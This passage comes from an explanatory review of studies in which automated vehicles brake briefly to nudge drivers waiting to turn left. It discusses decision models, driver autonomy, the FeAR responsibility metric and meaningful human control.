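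This is consistent with the missing nudge effect in overtaking but doesn't explain it. Mohammad and colleagues fitted the model to all their trials, including those with nudges, so the absence of a response helped determine the weights. The model also uses the car's true TTA, not the TTA participants perceived. If they couldn't see the braking, the fit would probably give TTA a low weight.

Some results carry over without refitting. *Knowing When to Move* (van Waveren, 2026), a master's thesis that Zgonnikov supervised, applied the same kind of model to a road too narrow for two cars, where neither driver has priority. Participants watched three-second videos and pressed a key to drive on or wait. A model fitted to 36 people in a laboratory predicted the main patterns in the choices and response times of 175 people online. But van Waveren had to estimate the parameter values again for the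 left-turn nudging data. The form of the model seems to suit several kinds of encounter, but an AV couldn't reuse the parameter values from one in another.

The thesis also found that the oncoming car's speed usually worked better in the formula than its distance. All versions underestimated how long people took in ambiguous situations, which matters because a nudge is supposed to help hesitant drivers.

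### Rival models and individual drivers

In *Knowing When to Move*, a literature review with the same main title as the thesis, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) cover 28 publications that apply models of this family to traffic. They disclose that 23 of these share at least one author with the review. Van Waveren, who did the first round of screening, had written none of the 28.

The review finds reasonable support for the idea that people accumulate evidence. Seven publications compared accumulation with a rule by which people react as soon as a cue passes a threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. However, accumulation models don't consistently predict behaviour better than other models. A statistical regression predicted better when drivers brake, and a threshold model matched pedestrians' crossing decisions in more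 conditions than an accumulation model that was reused without refitting.

The studies also disagree on whether boundaries shrink. Shrinking boundaries were necessary in the 2022 left-turn study and improved the fit in one study of pedestrians, but brought no benefit in the nudging and overtaking experiments. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that the longer distances in the 2022 study may have changed how much time pressure drivers felt, and that having response times for Stay decisions as well made the later estimates more reliable. A fixed boundary is the simpler choice for the nudging data, but the studies don't yet show that boundaries are fixed in left turns generally.

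Only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on data that had not been used to fit it. Half of them, including both nudging studies, fitted a single set of values to everyone's pooled decisions. Bontje and colleagues point out that such values may not describe any individual driver. The 2022 study fitted each driver separately, and some seemed to decide mostly by distance and hardly by TTA. These drivers would probably respond little to a brief dip in speed, even if a model of the average driver predicted otherwise.

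## What this influence means for drivers' agency and human control

The braking nudge changed some drivers' decisions, but Zgonnikov and colleagues don't recommend that AVs use it. They write that they can't yet say whether such nudges are useful as communication. One worry is that the manoeuvre is ambiguous, because the AV seems to yield and then claims its priority. The team cites two earlier studies, by Miller and colleagues and by Rettenmaier and colleagues, in which ambiguous signals from AVs had harmful effects. Some of their own participants disliked the manoeuvre, and an AV's passengers may dislike it too. They say much more research is needed on how much discomfort or lost trust inside the AV is justified by a benefit outside it.

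A single encounter involves only a second of braking and a few seconds of waiting, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. Zgonnikov and colleagues cite Himmelreich (2018), who argues that even mundane driving choices can have large effects, good or bad, once many AVs make them. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which Zgonnikov co-wrote, notes that human drivers settle such cases one at a time, while the engineers of an AV have to settle them for all its copies at once. If the simulator result carried over to real roads, which nobody has shown, about 1,000 out of 10,000 waiting drivers would turn in front of an AV that they would otherwise have let pass.

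### Whether the driver benefits

A nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense leaves every option open and is easy to avoid. Brief braking by an automated vehicle meets both conditions, because the human driver can still turn or wait, and a driver who waits anyway loses about a quarter of a second.

Thaler and Sunstein also wanted nudges to benefit the person being nudged. *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, a position paper by Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), argues that designers of software that steers people's decisions should be able to show a distinct and measurable benefit to that person. This is harder to show for braking. A driver who turns first saves a few seconds but has to cross the path of an oncoming car. Part of the benefit goes to the AV, which could plan with less uncertainty. The only nudge that clearly worked made drivers more likely to turn first, the choice that depends on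 judging the gap correctly.

The AV's braking also makes the gap harder to judge, because the AV is about to speed up again. Go responses take 0.6 seconds on average. If the AV starts with a time to arrival (TTA) of 5.5 seconds, its TTA at that point overstates the time the driver has by about a quarter of a second. At the end of the braking, the error is 1.5 seconds. The nudge can therefore most mislead the slow, hesitant drivers it should help. The team's measures don't show whether anyone turned with too little room as a result.

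The argument for nudging drivers is that it could prevent a worse encounter. A driver who hesitates before going leaves the AV less room than one who goes at once, so the AV may have to brake hard. Zgonnikov and colleagues describe early preventive action as a way to avoid interacting "the hard way", and suggest that other machines that share space with people could also benefit from it. They call their own example speculative. The nudge did not make drivers decide faster, and nobody has yet measured whether it reduces conflicts.

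An AV can't avoid influencing drivers, since even holding its speed makes some people go and others wait. Nallur and colleagues make a similar point about software. Every screen presents its options in some order, so there may be no environment without nudges. This weakens the objection to an AV influencing drivers at all, but it doesn't answer the objection to how a nudging AV does it, because an AV that holds its speed, unlike one that nudges, shows drivers the gap they will actually get.

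### Influence that drivers may not notice

Zgonnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a short, subtle manoeuvre may influence drivers by changing how large the gap appears, without their consciously noticing the manoeuvre. According to Nallur and colleagues, the most obvious risk of nudging is that it violates people's autonomy by bypassing their reasoning. A driver who doesn't notice the braking can't decide to disregard it, so it matters less that disregarding it would be easy. The driver waiting to turn also never agreed to take part, unlike the AV's passengers, who chose to ride in it.

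One reply is that nudges don't have to be hidden to work. Nallur, Renaud and colleagues cite a study by Zimmermann and Renaud, which found that making a nudge visible did not reduce its effect. They conclude that designers have no good reason to hide one.

At a junction, though, a driver could not read a message on a car 80 metres away, think about it and decide in 0.6 seconds. Disclosure would have to come earlier, for example in driving lessons or through a marking that people learn to recognise.

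The effect of telling drivers about the nudge probably depends on why it works. If drivers go because the gap looks larger than it will be, telling them so should weaken the effect, but if the braking prompts an undecided driver to make up their mind, the effect could survive. Researchers could test this by explaining the manoeuvre to half of their participants beforehand. The result would also matter ethically, because influence that still works on people who understand it is much easier to defend. Disclosure could also backfire. Nallur and colleagues list two known risks of nudging that seem relevant here: people do the opposite out of irritation, and they come to distrust whoever designed the choice.

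### Measuring the options left to the driver

How free the driver is depends partly on physical room. Ashwin George, a co-author of the nudging paper, has developed a measure of this with Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Abbink and Zgonnikov, which they call feasible action-space reduction (FeAR). They introduced it in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023). Their starting point is that a road user can't choose to do nothing, since standing still affects others as well. They therefore compare what a road user did with what others could normally expect, for example that a moving car keeps its speed and direction. The FeAR of road user $i$ on road user $j$ is

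$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j(\text{expected move of } i) - V_j(\text{actual move of } i)}{V_j(\text{expected move of } i)}$$

where $V_j$ is the amount of collision-free action open to $j$. The result can't go above 1 or below −1. At 1, $i$ has left $j$ no safe action at all. George and colleagues call a move assertive if the value is positive and courteous if it is negative.

In the 2023 version, road users moved on a grid, and the team counted each one's feasible moves. In one example, a road user steps towards another and cuts the other's feasible moves from six to five, for a FeAR of 1/6, or 0.17. Stepping away raises the number to seven, for a FeAR of −0.17. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to accelerations of any strength and direction in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*.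 They describe a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so the robot's FeAR is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot 10% more options, so the pedestrian's FeAR is −0.1.

At a junction, braking is often courteous and accelerating is often assertive. George and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching an intersection, where one car's acceleration usually forces the other to slow down. But the geometry can reverse this. In one of the 2025 examples, slowing was assertive (0.1) and accelerating was courteous (−0.2), because the accelerating road user got out of the other's way sooner. Similarly, an AV that drives quickly through a junction helps a driver who has already decided to wait.

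The team has not applied FeAR to the nudging experiment in these papers, and the measure doesn't suit it well. The 2025 version treats each action as an acceleration that stays constant throughout the period studied. Over one second, an AV that starts with a TTA of 5.5 seconds stays more than 60 metres from the driver whether it brakes or not, so braking changes none of the driver's options and its FeAR is zero. Over six seconds, an AV that kept braking would stop about 50 metres away, so every turn would be safe and the braking would count as very courteous. But the nudging AV doesn't keep braking, so the six-second result depends on the same false assumption a driver makes when they take the braking as a sign that the AV will yield.

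If the two halves of the nudge were scored separately instead, the AV would probably rate as courteous while it brakes and assertive while it speeds up. As a whole, the nudge leaves the driver slightly more room than constant speed does. George and colleagues leave sequences of actions to future work. They also ignore the direction a road user is facing, which is reasonable for pedestrians but less so for cars, because cars can't move sideways.

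The choice of expected move matters as much here as it did for Sun and colleagues' courteous controller. If people come to expect AVs to slow down for waiting drivers, an AV that holds its speed becomes assertive. George and colleagues consider defining expected moves that people will accept to be an open problem, and they want people from several disciplines and those affected to help solve it.

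FeAR also leaves out what people perceive, and much of the nudge's effect seems to depend on perception. In the overtaking experiment, strong braking gave drivers more room, but they behaved as before. At the junction, the lasting gain in room was tiny, yet about one decision in ten changed. A car's effect on someone's options is therefore not always a good measure of its influence on them.

According to George and colleagues, a courteous road user has less causal responsibility for another road user's actions. Suppose a driver turned because an AV braked, and the AV then sped up and hit them. A low FeAR value for the braking would reveal little about who was at fault. The researchers stress that causal responsibility is only one condition for blame, and that one must also ask what those involved knew and why they acted. These questions take priority when the braking is a nudge, because its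 designers would have programmed it to change what the driver does.

Calculating FeAR for each AV separately can miss the combined effect of several AVs. Suppose two AVs in neighbouring lanes both speed up and close the same gap. If either had held its speed, the other would still have closed the gap, so each has a FeAR of zero. To address such cases, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) calculate FeAR for groups as well as individuals in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*.

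### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control concerns the people behind the software. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Meaningful human control*. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to people's moral reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it must properly understand, technically and morally, what it can do and what effects it may have.

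Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include four of the nudging paper's five authors, turn these conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. Their main driving example is the person inside a partly automated car, and they don't discuss nudging. Still, two of the properties are directly relevant to a driver outside the AV.

One aim is for people and AI systems to have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. To achieve this, the authors recommend that designers build tested models of human behaviour into the software that plans interactions. The drift-diffusion model is a candidate. But drivers also need to understand the AV. An AV that uses such a model to time its braking may predict the driver fairly well while the driver misjudges what the AV will do next.

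The other property is meant to be fair to the person responsible. It requires that people's responsibility not exceed their authority, and that their authority not exceed their ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that warns its driver of danger only at the last second, which leaves the driver in charge but barely able to act. A driver who turns left in front of a nudging AV could end up in a similar position. Priority rules make that driver responsible for judging the gap, but the AV changes how the gap looks and then shrinks it when the driver may already be moving.

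The remaining properties would apply mainly to the company that runs the AV. The company would have to specify in advance, on both moral and technical grounds, the situations in which the AV may and may not act. It would also have to keep records that link the AV's actions to human decisions. For a nudge, these records should show who allowed the AV to brake to influence people, and on what evidence.

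### Whose reasons the AV should follow

In the nudging experiment, influence ran only from the AV to the driver. Writing about meaningful human control, Calvert and Zgonnikov argue that control by the person inside an AV is not enough. Policymakers, manufacturers, road authorities and people driving or walking near AVs should also be able to influence how these vehicles behave, and should take appropriate responsibility for it. Calvert and Zgonnikov don't mention nudging, but their argument suggests a different design. An AV could brake briefly and speed up again only if the driver stayed put. If the driver began to turn, it would keep its speed low. Braking would then give the driver a real chance to turn, whereas the AV in the experiment would have sped up regardless. The AV would lose more time whenever a driver took that chance.

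Calvert and Zgonnikov also want regulators to examine how an automated vehicle interacts with the people inside and outside it. Regulators used to test vehicles and drivers separately, but manufacturers now program behaviour into the vehicle.

The same article reports the views of 11 experts from research, industry and government who attended a workshop, views its authors say are not necessarily their own. The participants expected new kinds of accidents as human drivers meet AVs that move in unfamiliar ways. They also proposed ongoing safety certification that would cover software updates. Such an update could well introduce a nudge and change overnight how a whole fleet treats waiting drivers.

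The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 AV experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, what an AV should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories and noted whose reasons each one represented, such as those of passengers, other road users or lawmakers. Some answers support nudging. Two experts wanted AVs to influence others cooperatively, for instance by choosing their speed and spacing in a merge so that people respond safely, and another warned against excessive caution that disrupts traffic.

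Other answers from the experts count against nudging. One expert said that slowing down can tell pedestrians that the AV is yielding or inviting them to cross. If drivers read slowing the same way, a nudging AV seems to invite them to go, then withdraws the invitation a second later. Another expert wanted AVs to avoid harsh braking and needless yielding for their passengers' sake. A nudge aimed at a driver who was going to wait anyway might well count as both harsh braking and needless yielding.

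The researchers also showed the experts a case in which an AV could overtake a slow cyclist only by crossing a double yellow line. The experts consistently put safety first, were more flexible about the traffic rule, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. If safety comes first, smoother traffic would not justify a nudge until someone had shown that the nudge doesn't lead to more dangerous turns. All of these answers came from specialists, and the drivers an AV would nudge might see the matter differently.

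Checking whether people have meaningful control is difficult even for those inside the car. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues had 24 people supervise a partly automated car in a simulator. In every automated trial the car steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had felt, how responsible they had felt and whether the car had understood their intentions. The team had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements of the driving, and found one of them. The more the driver and the car had steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. Contrary to the team's expectations, people who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control.

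The car followed a recorded path with fixed settings, so people could feel understood by a machine that did not adapt to them. The researchers treat their results as preliminary because the group was small and uniform. Even so, the finding is a warning for future studies of nudging. Drivers who say they felt free to choose may be right, but those studies would also need to record whether the car responded to what they did.
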